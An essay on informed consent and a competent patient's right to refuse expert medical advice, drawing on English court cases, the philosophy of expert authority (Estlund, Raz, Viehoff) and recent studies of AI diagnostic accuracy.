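# Medical expertise, informed consent and the patient's right to refuse better advice

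## Consent, refusal and the question of who decides

Informed consent is permission for treatment that a person gives voluntarily, with the capacity to make the decision and adequate information about it. Outside emergencies, doctors generally need it before they operate or put a patient on a machine, and a competent adult can stop them by withholding it. Doctors must respect that refusal even if it is mistaken, even when they know far more about the illness than the patient does, and even when the patient will die as a result. This is of interest well beyond hospitals because experts do not have the final say even in a field where hardly anyone doubts that they exist.

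In September 2015 a woman of about fifty, whom the English courts call C, took sixty paracetamol tablets with champagne. She survived with liver and kidney damage and needed dialysis for four hours three times a week. Her liver consultant called the outlook excellent and put her kidneys' chance of recovery at 85 to 95 per cent, falling below 20 per cent if they had not recovered within three months. Without dialysis she would probably die within five to ten days. C refused further dialysis. She was exhausted and in pain, feared needing dialysis for life, and did not want to be old or poor or to live without what she called her sparkle. She told one psychiatrist that she knew she could get better but did not want to.

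The hospital asked the Court of Protection for authority to dialyse her, under restraint if necessary. The court deals with adults in England and Wales who may lack capacity. Its judgment, *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (2015), shows that the case was close. Two experienced psychiatrists thought that C lacked capacity because she could not weigh her good prognosis. A third thought that she had capacity, but Mr Justice MacDonald found that psychiatrist's report seriously deficient. He saw from the hospital notes that her doctors had not been as consistently hopeful with her as the psychiatrists supposed. He also concluded that C had taken in the prognosis and given it no weight, which a person with capacity may do. He wrote that many people would call her decision unwise and some would call it immoral, but that neither was evidence of incapacity. C had died by April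 2016, according to *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and Another*, an online summary of the case.

Once the judge had found that she had capacity, he had no power to interfere. The UK Human Rights Blog's *The “socialite” who rejected life saving treatment* (2015) explained that continuing treatment against the refusal of a patient with capacity is unlawful, even if the refusal seems irrational to everyone else. MacDonald said expressly that the doctors could go on offering dialysis and trying to persuade her, in keeping with their duty to her as their patient.

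A doctor's reluctance to stop treatment is no defence either. In the High Court case *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002), a 43-year-old social worker who was paralysed from the neck down wanted her ventilator switched off. The hospital accepted from August 2001 that she could decide for herself, but her clinicians could not bring themselves to switch it off. They offered instead to reduce the machine's breaths gradually over about three weeks, which she refused. The judge ruled that treating her against her wishes had been an unlawful trespass and awarded her a nominal £100, as The Independent's *Miss B* reported. Doctors who feel unable to carry out a competent patient's wishes must find others who will, according to the case summary *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust*.

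### What makes consent informed

*Informed Consent*, Nir Eyal's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats the phrase as shorthand for informed, voluntary consent from someone with decisional capacity.

Information covers at least what the doctor proposes to do, the serious risks and the alternatives. Janet Malek's *Informed Consent*, another encyclopedia entry, divides this element into the doctor's disclosure and the patient's understanding, since a patient can fail to understand even a perfect explanation. Voluntariness rules out coercion, such as a threat to withdraw care, and subtler pressure, such as a slanted presentation of the options. Decisional capacity is the ability to understand, appreciate, reason about and communicate a particular decision. Because capacity depends on the decision, a patient in Malek's example may be able to consent to a drip but not to invasive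 surgery.

Consent also applies to a specific act by another person, under some description of that act. A man who agrees to a cancer examination has not agreed to whatever else the doctor might think useful once he is on the table.

These conditions apply to valid consent, but a refusal can be binding without meeting all of them. Eyal describes a man with full capacity who refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, and there is no time to correct him. His decision is uninformed, but doctors still may not operate on him by force. Capacity is harder to dispense with. In English law, a court that finds a patient lacks capacity may decide for the patient, according to the patient's best interests.

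### Refusing a treatment and demanding one

A patient's right to refuse treatment does not come with a matching right to demand it. The fullest English discussion of this point is the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Burke v General Medical Council* (2005). Leslie Burke had a degenerative brain disease and knew that one day he would need food and water through a tube. He feared that doctors would decide his life was no longer worth living and withdraw the tube while he could still object. A High Court judge granted him sweeping declarations that, in effect, his own wish would decide the matter.

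The Court of Appeal set those declarations aside but told Burke that his fear was groundless. A doctor who deliberately ended a competent patient's life by stopping tube feeding, against the patient's wish to live, would have no defence to a charge of murder. But the duty to feed Burke came from the hospital's general duty to care for the people it admits, and his wish only reinforced it.

For treatment in general, the judges endorsed a sequence that the General Medical Council, the doctors' regulator, had put to them. The doctor decides which treatments are clinically indicated, meaning they would benefit the patient overall, then offers them and explains their risks and benefits. The patient accepts one of them or none, for good reasons, bad reasons or no reason. If the patient asks for a different treatment, the doctor should discuss it. A doctor who concludes that it is not clinically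 indicated need not provide it, but should offer to arrange a second opinion.

Patients can therefore refuse any option they are offered, but someone else decides what the options are. This is a smaller power than talk of a "right to choose" suggests, and it leaves experts with considerable influence over what happens. Patients' power is limited in this way partly because a demand makes a claim on other people. Eyal gives the example of the waiting list for organs. However clearly and freely a patient wants the next kidney, they have no right to it if it should go to someone higher on the list.

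It is not always easy to tell refusing advice from demanding treatment. The Court of Appeal (2023) heard the case of JJ, a patient who wanted boiled sweets, biscuits and crisps although he was on a prescribed soft diet and ran a high risk of choking to death. From JJ's side, this looks like declining advice about what to eat. The judges noted that one could equally describe it as a demand for treatment that his doctors did not think indicated, since somebody had to hand him the sweets. The judge who refused him permission to appeal had taken the second view, and observed that nobody could compel medical professionals to act in that way.

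The distinction is harder to apply when the patient cannot speak. Robert Barnor, aged 68, had a series of strokes from April 2025, never regained consciousness and came to depend on dialysis. His family believed that he responded to them and wanted treatment to continue. In February 2026 the hospital told them that it would stop, and presented this as a clinical decision about what to offer. One of its expert advisers had written that, on this basis, neither patient nor family could demand the treatment. His daughter won the right to bring the dispute before a judge in *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier NHS Trust* (2026), decided by the Court of Appeal. The court repeated that it could not force doctors to give treatment they thought inappropriate, according to Fox News' *Hospital broke law withdrawing patient's life support over family's objections, court rules*. But it held that withdrawing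 life support from a patient without capacity remains a question of best interests, so a hospital cannot keep such a dispute out of court simply by calling it clinical. Barnor died on the morning of the day set for the new hearing.

### From concealment to consent

For most of its history medicine ran on trust in the doctor's judgement. Among the ancient Greek writings that go under the name of Hippocrates is the advice to "conceal most things from the patient", to give orders cheerfully, and to reveal nothing about the patient's present or future condition. (Eyal quotes it as part of the Hippocratic Oath. It belongs to a different treatise, the *Decorum*.)

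American accounts of the change usually begin with Mary Schloendorff, who entered New York Hospital in January 1908 with a stomach complaint. Her doctors found a lump and proposed to examine it under ether. She agreed but, by her own account, told several staff that there must be no operation. A surgeon removed a fibroid tumour while she was unconscious. She developed gangrene in her left arm and lost some fingers.

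The best-known sentence in the field comes from *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914), decided by the Court of Appeals of New York. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every sane adult is entitled to "determine what shall be done with his own body", and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault, except in an emergency when the patient is unconscious. He cited earlier cases from Illinois and Minnesota for the principle. It did not help Schloendorff, because she had sued the hospital, and the court held that a charitable hospital was not liable for wrongs committed by its physicians, who were not its servants. Lombardo (2025), in *The Craze for Legal Proceedings*, examined the hospital's archive and concluded that her testimony was almost certainly true. Officials had known this, and had followed a policy more than thirty years old of denying all liability.

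Cardozo's rule required only permission, so a surgeon could satisfy it even if the patient agreed with very little idea of what the operation involved. According to Malek, an American court first required physicians to give patients the information relevant to their decision in *Salgo v. Leland Stanford* in 1957, and several later judgments established this as a settled duty.

Consent rules for research on human subjects developed separately, and more in response to scandal than to litigation. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, a response to the Nazi medical experiments, called the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Abuses continued after the Code. In 1966 Henry Beecher described twenty-two ethically problematic studies in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. From 1932 until 1972, researchers in the Tuskegee study followed the course of untreated syphilis in poor Black men without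 their knowledge or consent.

Bioethicists took up informed consent in earnest in the 1970s. Writers such as Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made the patient's autonomy the leading justification for consent, and a large literature developed on what makes consent valid. In the early 1980s the American Medical Association's Judicial Council and a US presidential commission both issued statements that included the duty to inform. Eyal thinks recent scholarship and regulation may have retreated a little from the most demanding versions of informed consent, especially in research.

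### Plato's physician

Plato used the doctor's authority as an argument against democracy. In the *Republic* he wrote that a sick man must go to the physician, and that whoever wants to be governed must go "to him who is able to govern". Nobody votes on how to set a broken leg, so by this comparison it seems odd to vote on war or taxation, where mistakes do more harm. The *Laws* contains a jibe at doctors who explain themselves, on the ground that the patient wants "to get well" and not to become a doctor, but the same dialogue also praises the physician who persuades before he prescribes.

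Democrats have a well-known reply, based on a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, that Plato is right that government needs knowledge but wrong about where to find it. Suppose that a question has a correct answer, that voters judge it independently, and that each is right with the same probability *p*, greater than one half. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. If *p* is 0.6, a majority of three voters is right about 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 98 per cent. A large group of mediocre judges can therefore be right more often than one good judge.

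Eyal's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the reply does not work in medicine. One patient decides, usually without medical training, and there are no other voters whose errors could cancel out the patient's own. If anything, the theorem favours the doctors, because several consultants who examine the evidence and agree are much closer to Condorcet's jury than the patient is. Yet the patient can overrule them all. Medicine is therefore the harder case for Plato's critics. Someone who rejects his politics only because crowds are wise, and who also believes that C's doctors had to respect her refusal, needs another reason for the second belief.

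The political philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone should rule because they know best. On this view, a person can be right about what ought to be done and still have no standing to order anyone to do it.

Eyal imagines patients who refuse treatment that highly reliable algorithms or language models predict they would be glad to have had. The political counterpart would be an AI system that forecasts the effects of a tax or a housing law more accurately than voters or their ministers can. If medicine is right that knowing better does not give someone the authority to command, C's case does not by itself settle whether the same holds in politics, even with an adviser that accurate. Her refusal mainly risked her own life, whereas a majority that votes down good advice also decides for the people who would have taken it.

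## Why knowing better does not by itself give a right to command

A neurologist tells a man who has had a seizure that he should stop driving, and a month later a court orders him to stop. The neurologist's advice gives him a reason to believe that he is a danger on the road, but he loses that reason if he finds out that she was looking at another patient's scan. The court order gives him a duty to stay off the road, which lasts until a court lifts the order, even if the judge misread the evidence. Philosophers would say that the neurologist has epistemic authority, meaning that what she says gives others reason to believe it. The court has practical authority, the power to give others a duty to act by directing them to.

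The political philosopher Daniel Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, separates practical authority from two other reasons for keeping the law. People have a duty not to murder whether or not a statute forbids it, and they have a reason to pay their taxes if they will otherwise go to prison. Neither reason depends on the law's having any authority. A directive from a practical authority, however, creates a new duty. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, explains that in the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory, a command gives its subject a reason to act and also an "exclusionary" reason, which is a reason not to act on otherwise valid considerations against obeying. A driver banned by a court, for example, is not supposed to weigh the court order against the length of his bus journey.

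Doctors normally have only epistemic authority. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) thinks it sensible to defer to a medical expert, but adds that the doctor's right to perform procedures on a patient "comes mainly from our consent".

### Replacing one's beliefs or weighing the doctor's word

Philosophers disagree about how far a patient should defer to her doctor even in what she believes. Linda Zagzebski holds a view called preemption, on which an authority's belief "replaces my other reasons" for and against a proposition (quoted in Popowicz 2021, *Doctor Knows Best*). On the rival view, the doctor's word is strong evidence that the patient should add to her other evidence.

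Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gives what is probably the best argument for preemption. Suppose a doctor puts the chance that a lump is harmless at 95 per cent. The patient, alarmed by its size, lowers this to 80. But the doctor had already taken the size into account, and is better at judging what it means, so the patient has counted it twice. If she adjusts the estimate because of evidence the doctor has already considered, she moves away from the better judgement and most likely makes her own worse. Grundmann compares her reasons to the look of an object under a red lamp. Once someone knows about the lamp, the object's red appearance is no evidence of its colour, however vivid the red is.

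Grundmann states three limits to the argument. It fails if the patient has reason to think she knows something relevant that the doctor does not, if the doctor's judgement rests on matters outside the specialty, or if equally rational people could draw different conclusions from the same evidence. He regards these cases as unusual, but they are fairly common in a consulting room, because much of the evidence about an illness is available only to the patient. He accepts, for example, that a patient in terrible pain may reject a doctor's claim that a brain scan shows she feels none.

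Jennifer Lackey, who favours weighing, objects that preemption leaves people unable to reject plainly absurd advice. The standard example is a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. If the patient's own reasons don't count, she seems to have no grounds for rejecting this advice. Grundmann replies that she keeps all her reasons from outside the doctor's field, including any knowledge that other doctors disagree. He adds that true statements, such as those of relativity theory, can sound absurd to a beginner. His reply commits him to saying that patients must sometimes believe things that strike them as obviously false.

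Christoph Jäger makes a different criticism, which Popowicz takes up. People go to experts for understanding as well as true beliefs, and a patient who sets her own reasons aside may never see how the diagnosis fits with the rest of what she knows. Popowicz proposes a position between the two camps, in which a doctor has authority over how a patient reasons: which hypotheses are worth pursuing, what counts as good evidence and how much weight it deserves. For example, Popowicz suspected that a new foam mattress had caused a spreading rash, but dropped the idea when a dermatologist said, "Forget about the mattress". On this account, a doctor can guide, but not make, a patient's decision about whether to take a drug that will lower her quality of life but give her more time with her family.

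Grundmann's argument is hard to reject for a narrow question, such as the chance that a kidney will recover, but weighing or Popowicz's version of deference better describes what a sensible patient does in a whole consultation. The right to refuse does not depend on which account is right, because even complete deference about the facts leaves the decision with the patient. C, the woman who refused dialysis, could have accepted her consultant's hopeful estimate without reservation and still refused.

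### Estlund's missing premise

Estlund sets out the case for rule by the wise, which he calls epistocracy, as three claims:

1. The truth tenet: there are true standards, independent of any voting procedure, by which to judge political decisions.
2. The knowledge tenet: a relatively small number of people know those standards better than others do.
3. The authority tenet: their greater knowledge is a warrant for their having political authority over others.

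Estlund thinks democrats are wrong to attack the truth tenet or the knowledge tenet, as many do. If no political decision were better than any other, people who campaign for civil rights because they think the existing law unjust would be deeply confused about what they were doing. The knowledge tenet requires only that some people know more than others, not that anyone be infallible or even very wise. It is also compatible with the moral equality of persons, because people can deserve equal respect without being equally good judges of tax policy.

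He therefore grants the truth and knowledge tenets and rejects the authority tenet. Anyone who relies on it commits the expert/boss fallacy, and Estlund's retort to the would-be ruler is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" (He later carried the point over to paternalism, and the political philosopher Jason Brennan has replied to it.)

The inference from knowing better to having a right to command needs a further premise. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound, an online forum, Estlund considered the obvious candidate, that whoever in fact knows best what should be done may make and enforce the laws. If that were true, we could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by finding out whether Catholic doctrine was correct. Few non-Catholics would accept this, and many Catholics would not either. Estlund then replaced "Catholics" with "economists"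 and found the argument no better.

Estlund uses a principle of general acceptability to explain why expertise does not by itself give authority. Nobody has authority or legitimate coercive power over another person without a justification that is acceptable from all "qualified" points of view. A qualified view need not be true, but it must be free of certain defects, such as madness or viciousness, so the objections of a man who believes that his race should rule the others do not count. For any proposed group of rulers, someone with a qualified view could deny that the group is wiser than everyone else. Even real experts therefore cannot justify their rule by their expertise. Estlund had put this difficulty as the question "Who will know the knowers?" in the earlier paper *Making truth safe for democracy*.

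Estlund considers the objection that majority rule may fail the same test, because a reasonable person can doubt that majorities decide well. He replies that no one has authority by default, so every form of rule, including democracy, has to be justified. Giving some people more votes than others also makes one group permanently subject to another, so it needs an additional justification that equal voting does not.

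The acceptability requirement explains less in medicine, because almost no reasonable person denies that a kidney specialist knows more about kidneys than the patient does. If disagreement about who the experts are were the only obstacle to their authority, the specialist would have a strong claim to command. But Estlund treats the requirement as only one condition of legitimate coercion, so other objections can also be decisive. In his own example, a person who refuses sexual contact has settled the matter, whether or not the refusal is rational or even morally defensible. A refusal of surgery is decisive in much the same way, without anyone having to show that the surgeon's expertise is open to reasonable doubt.

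### Objections to the acceptability requirement

Viehoff also rejects epistocracy, but he does not want to rely on Estlund's requirement and lists three problems critics have found in it.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, questions whether the argument defeats epistocracy at all. The dissertation *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* points to one possible gap. It contends that reasonable people could reject procedures that raise the power of experts, but could not in the same way reject procedures that reduce the power of the ignorant. This has some merit, since it may well be easier to agree on who knows nothing about a question than on who knows most.

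David Enoch doubts that there is a principled way to separate qualified from unqualified views. Estlund admits that he has not fully drawn the line and says he will draw it on particular matters as his argument needs it, but he argues that everybody needs a line somewhere. If every objection counted, a bigot's belief that black people are inferior would defeat a law giving them the vote. The state could coerce atheists on Catholic grounds if only true objections counted and Catholicism were true. These are good reasons for a boundary between the two extremes, but they do not show where it should run, and the whole case against the experts depends on how many of their doubters count as reasonable.

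Steven Wall, as Viehoff summarises him, objects that it is unclear whether anyone can defend such requirements in a way that is both principled and internally consistent. Part of the difficulty is that the requirement is itself a premise in political justification, so it has to pass its own test. Estlund accepts this and adds that the requirement must also be true, since general acceptability alone would not be enough. Other critics wanted more support for the requirement. In his *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011), Estlund reports that David Copp called one of the requirement's key features a "stipulation" and that Gerald Gaus found the argument for it "very modest".

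These objections weaken the acceptability requirement more than they weaken the charge of fallacy. Even if the requirement were rejected, "I know best, so I should rule" would still be missing a step, and anyone using the argument would have to supply it.

### Raz's service conception

Raz's theory of authority comes closest to supplying it. He calls the theory the service conception because, on his view, an authority is legitimate only if it serves the people it commands. Kirby sets out the theory's three main conditions.

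The normal justification thesis is that a person would better conform to the reasons that already apply to her if she intends to be guided by the authority's commands than if she does not. The dependence thesis is that the authority must base its commands on its own attempt to weigh those reasons. The independence condition is that, on the matter in question, it must be better for her to conform to those reasons than to decide for herself.

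A woman with high blood pressure who has good reason to avoid a stroke will probably avoid one more reliably by taking the dose her doctor prescribes than by working out a dose from what she reads. The doctor chose the dose by considering her risk of stroke and the side effects, both of which already matter to her. This satisfies the normal justification and dependence theses, so a reliable doctor seems to be a practical authority. The inference from expertise to a right to command would then have the premise it needs, which is that people should obey those whose directions help them do what they already have reason to do.

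The independence condition limits how far this goes. Kirby connects it with Raz's idea of autonomy, on which people partly shape their own lives. By choosing projects, commitments and relationships, they help determine what is valuable for them. On some questions, deciding for oneself therefore matters more than deciding correctly. Viehoff mentions romantic choices as an example. Someone who married on the instructions of an infallible matchmaker would have lost something even if the marriage was happy.

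C had to decide whether she wanted to go on living if her life included dialysis. Raz's independence condition leaves that kind of decision to the individual. It probably does not cover the choice between five and ten milligrams of a blood pressure tablet, yet a patient with capacity may refuse the tablet as freely as C refused dialysis. Raz's theory therefore explains the right to refuse better in decisions that shape a life than in trivial ones, unless one adds that what enters a person's body is always for that person to decide.

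Other critics think the theory fails to capture what authority is. According to the publisher's summary of Raz's article *The Problem of Authority*, their most common complaint is that the service conception overlooks a special connection between rulers and ruled that political authority presupposes. Kenneth Himma puts the complaint more bluntly in his title, *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right to…*. If I would do better by obeying someone, I have a reason to listen to them, but it is less clear why that should give them a claim on my obedience.

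### Recognising the expert

Raz later refined his theory, writing that "to exist authorities must be knowable" (quoted in Kirby). If people cannot form reliable beliefs about who has legitimate authority, they cannot reliably benefit from obeying it. Placani (2021) argues that there are good reasons to doubt whether people can form such beliefs. Viehoff uses this knowability requirement to argue against epistocracy without relying on Estlund's acceptability requirement.

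He first separates two claims that the word "epistocracy" tends to blur. The expertise-obedience claim is that people must obey someone because that person is an expert. The expertise-office claim is that an office has authority for some other reason, such as the need for a single settled decision, and that experts should fill it. C's case shows the difference. Mr Justice MacDonald knew less psychiatry than the psychiatrists who gave evidence, but his ruling, not their opinions, bound the hospital. If a different judge had heard the case, that judge's ruling would have bound it instead. Good judgement is a reason to appoint someone as a judge, but the power to make binding orders comes from the office.

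Viehoff's main target is the claim about obedience. An expert's authority, if it exists, compensates for the weaknesses of the people who obey. It can do so only if they are better at recognising the expert and understanding the expert's directions than at judging the original question. He calls this the identifiability condition. An expert can therefore have authority over one person but not over her neighbour, if the neighbour cannot reliably tell the expert from a fraud.

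People can often meet the condition when they choose a doctor. Viehoff notes that a patient who cannot judge medical skill directly can find out where a doctor trained and how many malpractice suits the doctor has faced. Patients can also judge results without having the skill to produce them, so two patients with quite different ideas about medicine may both see that one doctor cures more people than her colleagues.

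Politics is harder, because laws are meant to settle what people should do all things considered, and that takes moral judgement. A government tells parents to send their children to school whether or not they care about education. People can check a supposed moral expert's record on such questions only against their own considered moral views. Two people who disagree about justice will therefore probably pick different experts, and neither expert will have authority over both of them. Political authority also needs convergence, meaning that most citizens must have reason to obey the same person.

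Viehoff considers one way around this. Citizens might all follow an expert whom they identify by some mark other than expertise, much as small children follow their parents without asking whether they are competent. He thinks this arrangement would deteriorate, because people who wanted power would acquire the mark without the expertise, and citizens who did not know why they were obeying would not notice when obeying stopped benefiting them.

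This argument assumes less than Estlund's, since it needs no line between reasonable and unreasonable people. But as Viehoff acknowledges, it depends on facts about societies with deep moral disagreement. It also applies less strongly to technical advice. Viehoff allows that if citizens already had a democratically imposed duty to limit the spread of a disease, a government's chief scientist might have authority over how they should do it. A similar question is whether citizens could identify an AI adviser as reliable.

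### When deference pays, and what it leaves out

Suppose that a patient who decides alone chooses well 60 per cent of the time. A true expert would choose well for her 90 per cent of the time and an impostor 40 per cent. Let *q* be the chance that the adviser she picks is a true expert. If she always does what the adviser recommends, her chance of choosing well is

0.9*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.5*q*.

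Deference gives her a better chance of being right than the 0.6 she has on her own only if *q*, her chance of picking a true expert, is greater than 0.4. If she picks a true expert 50 per cent of the time, deference raises her success rate from 60 to 65 per cent. If she does so only 30 per cent of the time, deference lowers her success rate to 55 per cent.

The threshold depends on the other figures. If the patient learns enough to choose well 75 per cent of the time alone, deference helps her only if she picks a true expert more than 70 per cent of the time. Viehoff's condition is stricter than the first result suggests, since he says that people must be more reliable at identifying the authority than at judging the question itself. Here a patient who is right 60 per cent of the time alone can gain from deference while picking true experts only half the time, because the impostors are still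 right fairly often. If they were always wrong, she would have to pick a true expert more than two-thirds of the time, and Viehoff's condition would hold.

In a country that licenses its doctors and prosecutes quacks, *q* may be close to 1. The patient then does well 90 per cent of the time if she defers and 60 per cent if she does not, so she would usually be foolish to reject the doctor's advice. But it does not follow that she has a duty to obey. Similarly, a man who ignores an excellent accountant and pays more tax than he needs to is foolish, but the accountant has no right to force him to take the advice.

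Viehoff gives an example in which expert advice does seem to bind. A passenger on a plane has a heart attack. A doctor on board cannot carry out the resuscitation himself, but he can tell another passenger what to do, and she ought to do it because he says so. Viehoff explains that she already had a duty to save a life when she could do so with little sacrifice, and she fulfils it by following the doctor's instructions. Without that duty, his instructions would not bind her, however expert he was. A patient does not usually owe it to anyone to be treated, so her doctor's expertise does not bind her in this way.

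The sum also works only if everyone agrees on what "choosing well" means. C's doctors could estimate the chance that her kidneys would recover, but that estimate could not settle whether she wanted the life she would have if they did.

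## Why sound advice may be refused: error, autonomy and other reasons

C's right to refuse dialysis could rest on the chance that her doctors were mistaken, either about her kidneys or about what was good for her. It could also rest on the idea that the decision was hers even if they were certainly right. While doctors are fallible, both reasons support letting competent patients refuse treatment. As medical advice improves, the first reason weakens because error becomes less likely, but the second would apply even if the advice were perfect.

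### Mill and the best judge

The philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote, "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." Mill was a utilitarian, and utilitarians judge rules by their effect on welfare, so he needed a reason to think that people do better when others leave them alone. According to Eyal's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists who argue in Mill's spirit say that patients are usually the best judges of their own good and care about it far more than their doctors do. Medical training also teaches doctors little about what a particular patient wants apart from health. On this view, consent protects patients from careless or overconfident doctors, and research subjects from investigators who would risk other people's health to advance science or their own careers.

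Doctors are wrong fairly often, at least early on. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) described a study in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, graded diagnoses of real emergency patients at several points between arrival and admission. At triage, the first assessment, one experienced doctor named the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 55.3 per cent of cases and another did so in 50 per cent, according to the magazine Reason. They had little information at that stage, and later tests can correct a first impression, so the figures do not mean that half of all patients are treated for the wrong disease.

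Asking more doctors does not always help, because Condorcet's theorem applies only if their mistakes are independent, which they may not be. If a standard treatment does not work, doctors who learned it from the same textbooks will all recommend it. A patient who turns it down will be better off, though probably by luck.

Patients make mistakes about medicine too, and probably more of them, which is a difficulty for Mill's followers. Eyal points out that sometimes everyone thinks a refusal is bad for the patient, including the family and even the patient before a change of heart. If good judgement were all that mattered, it might make sense to let families decide, an arrangement that some of its supporters call Confucian. Relatives know the patient well, and there are several of them, so one person's error may cancel out another's.

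### When the adviser improves

In October 2026, *Science* published a study of a diagnostic system built by Microsoft. Lapid (2026) explained in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* that the system works through a case in stages. It chooses questions for the patient, orders tests based on the answers and revises its hypotheses as the results arrive.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study. They took 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and gave each participant, human or machine, only a short opening summary. A language model acting as "gatekeeper" held the full file and released a finding only when asked for it. Another model, the "judge", compared the final diagnosis with the published one and accepted it if any difference would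 leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged. Microsoft's system used a single language model to play a panel of five doctors. For example, one kept a ranked list of likely diseases, and another looked for evidence against the most likely one.

In the *Science* version, the system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47 per cent.

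The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because the 21 who took part in the 2025 version were generalists, most of them in primary care, who would normally send such patients to a specialist. The study included no specialist teams. It also had no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. When a contestant ordered a test that the published case did not mention, the gatekeeper generated a fictitious but plausible result.

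When doctors marked 112 of the diagnoses themselves, they disagreed with the judge on only five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict. This suggests that the judge did not favour the system, even though both ran on the same OpenAI model in the 2025 version. A more important limit is that the simulation stopped at the diagnosis, so it did not show whether patients would have recovered, and no patient in it turned down a treatment. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess.

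The Harvard study avoids some of these problems because its emergency patients were real. OpenAI's o1 model identified the exact diagnosis or a very close one at triage in 67.1 per cent of cases, ahead of both doctors. Two other doctors marked the answers without knowing which came from the model. Reason noted that o1 was already an older model, so the best current systems probably have a larger lead.

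Other results are less favourable to AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* described a test of 21 general-purpose models on 29 standard cases. All of them got the final diagnosis right more than 90 per cent of the time, but they were poor at listing the diseases that might explain the symptoms. That list matters to a patient who has to decide before the diagnosis is settled.

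Andrew Parsons, a doctor who studies how other doctors make decisions, argued in The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) that a correct diagnosis is only half the job, and that doctors still have the advantage in the other half, deciding what to do about it. The Harvard study gives some reason to doubt this. In that study, o1 and human doctors answered questions about the next steps in five cases drawn from real patients, and o1 averaged 89 per cent against the doctors' 34. Five cases are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that nobody should base the right to refuse on the assumption that humans will always be better at choosing treatments.

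Parsons also mentions a 2024 study in which ChatGPT, working alone, diagnosed complex cases better than doctors, even when the doctors could use ChatGPT. Evidently, a person can read an accurate answer and still make the wrong decision. Someone who cared only about avoiding errors might conclude that the machine should decide instead.

A small calculation shows how the argument from error weakens. Suppose a patient has two options, only one of them right, and that patient and adviser make their mistakes independently. The patient is right with probability *p* and the adviser with probability *a*. If they disagree, the chance that the patient is the one who is right is

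*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *p*)].

If *p* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.9, this is 0.06/0.42, or about one in seven. If *a* rises to 0.99, the result falls to about one in 67, and a rule that protects every refusal then protects 66 mistakes for each good decision. A utilitarian could still defend the rule by counting the harm of forced treatment. Dialysing C against her will, for instance, might have meant restraining her at every session. But that defence would fail whenever the medical benefit outweighed that harm.

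Two other parts of Mill's case hold up for longer. One is that patients know things their advisers do not. In one of Microsoft's cases, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. A language model working without the panel identified an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitiser first, and the patient's admission led to the right answer at less than a quarter of the cost. Patients' knowledge is a good reason for an adviser to ask questions, but it does not show that patients should have the final say once the adviser has the answers.

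The point about motives is harder to answer, because an accurate adviser may be working for someone else. One member of Microsoft's simulated panel was assigned to veto expensive tests unlikely to reveal much. That may be sensible medicine, but a hospital could adjust the same role to suit its budget, and patients would have trouble telling the difference. The power to refuse gives them some protection against an adviser that knows best but does not act in their interests. Very little of Mill's argument would apply to an adviser that was both infallible and wholly devoted to the patient.

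### Three meanings of autonomy

Beauchamp and Childress describe an autonomous person as someone who acts freely "in accordance with a self-chosen plan", much as an independent government manages its territory. On this account, forced dialysis would have wronged C by replacing her plan with her doctors', however good theirs was.

Self-rule in this sense explains less than it seems to. Eyal imagines a surgeon who takes advantage of a patient's anaesthesia to carry out an experimental procedure. This grossly violates consent, but it hardly interferes with the patient's actions, because the patient is unconscious. He also compares a testicular examination done without consent to a doctor's close look, from across the desk, at a mole on a patient's cheek. Both check for cancer and disrupt the patient's plans about equally, but only the testicular examination is a serious wrong. The difference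 seems to lie in the body and which part of it the doctor touches.

Overriding people's choices can even increase their autonomy. David Velleman argued that the option of voluntary euthanasia exposes patients to family pressure to take it, so removing the option might make patients freer. If doctors aimed only to increase autonomy, they might sometimes achieve this by forcing an antidote on a patient who had refused it.

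A different defence is that making one's own decisions is good for a person. People may be more satisfied with care that fits their values, and they may live better lives, and deserve more credit for them, if they make their own choices. But Gerald Dworkin pointed out that choosing also brings agonising, blame for mistakes and pressure from relatives. If a refusal leads to death or permanent injury, the harm will usually outweigh a small gain in autonomy. Eyal finds no theory of well-being, whether based on pleasure, satisfied desires or a list of objective goods, on which consent always makes a patient's life better. An infallible adviser would account for the benefits of choosing and would sometimes still recommend forced treatment.

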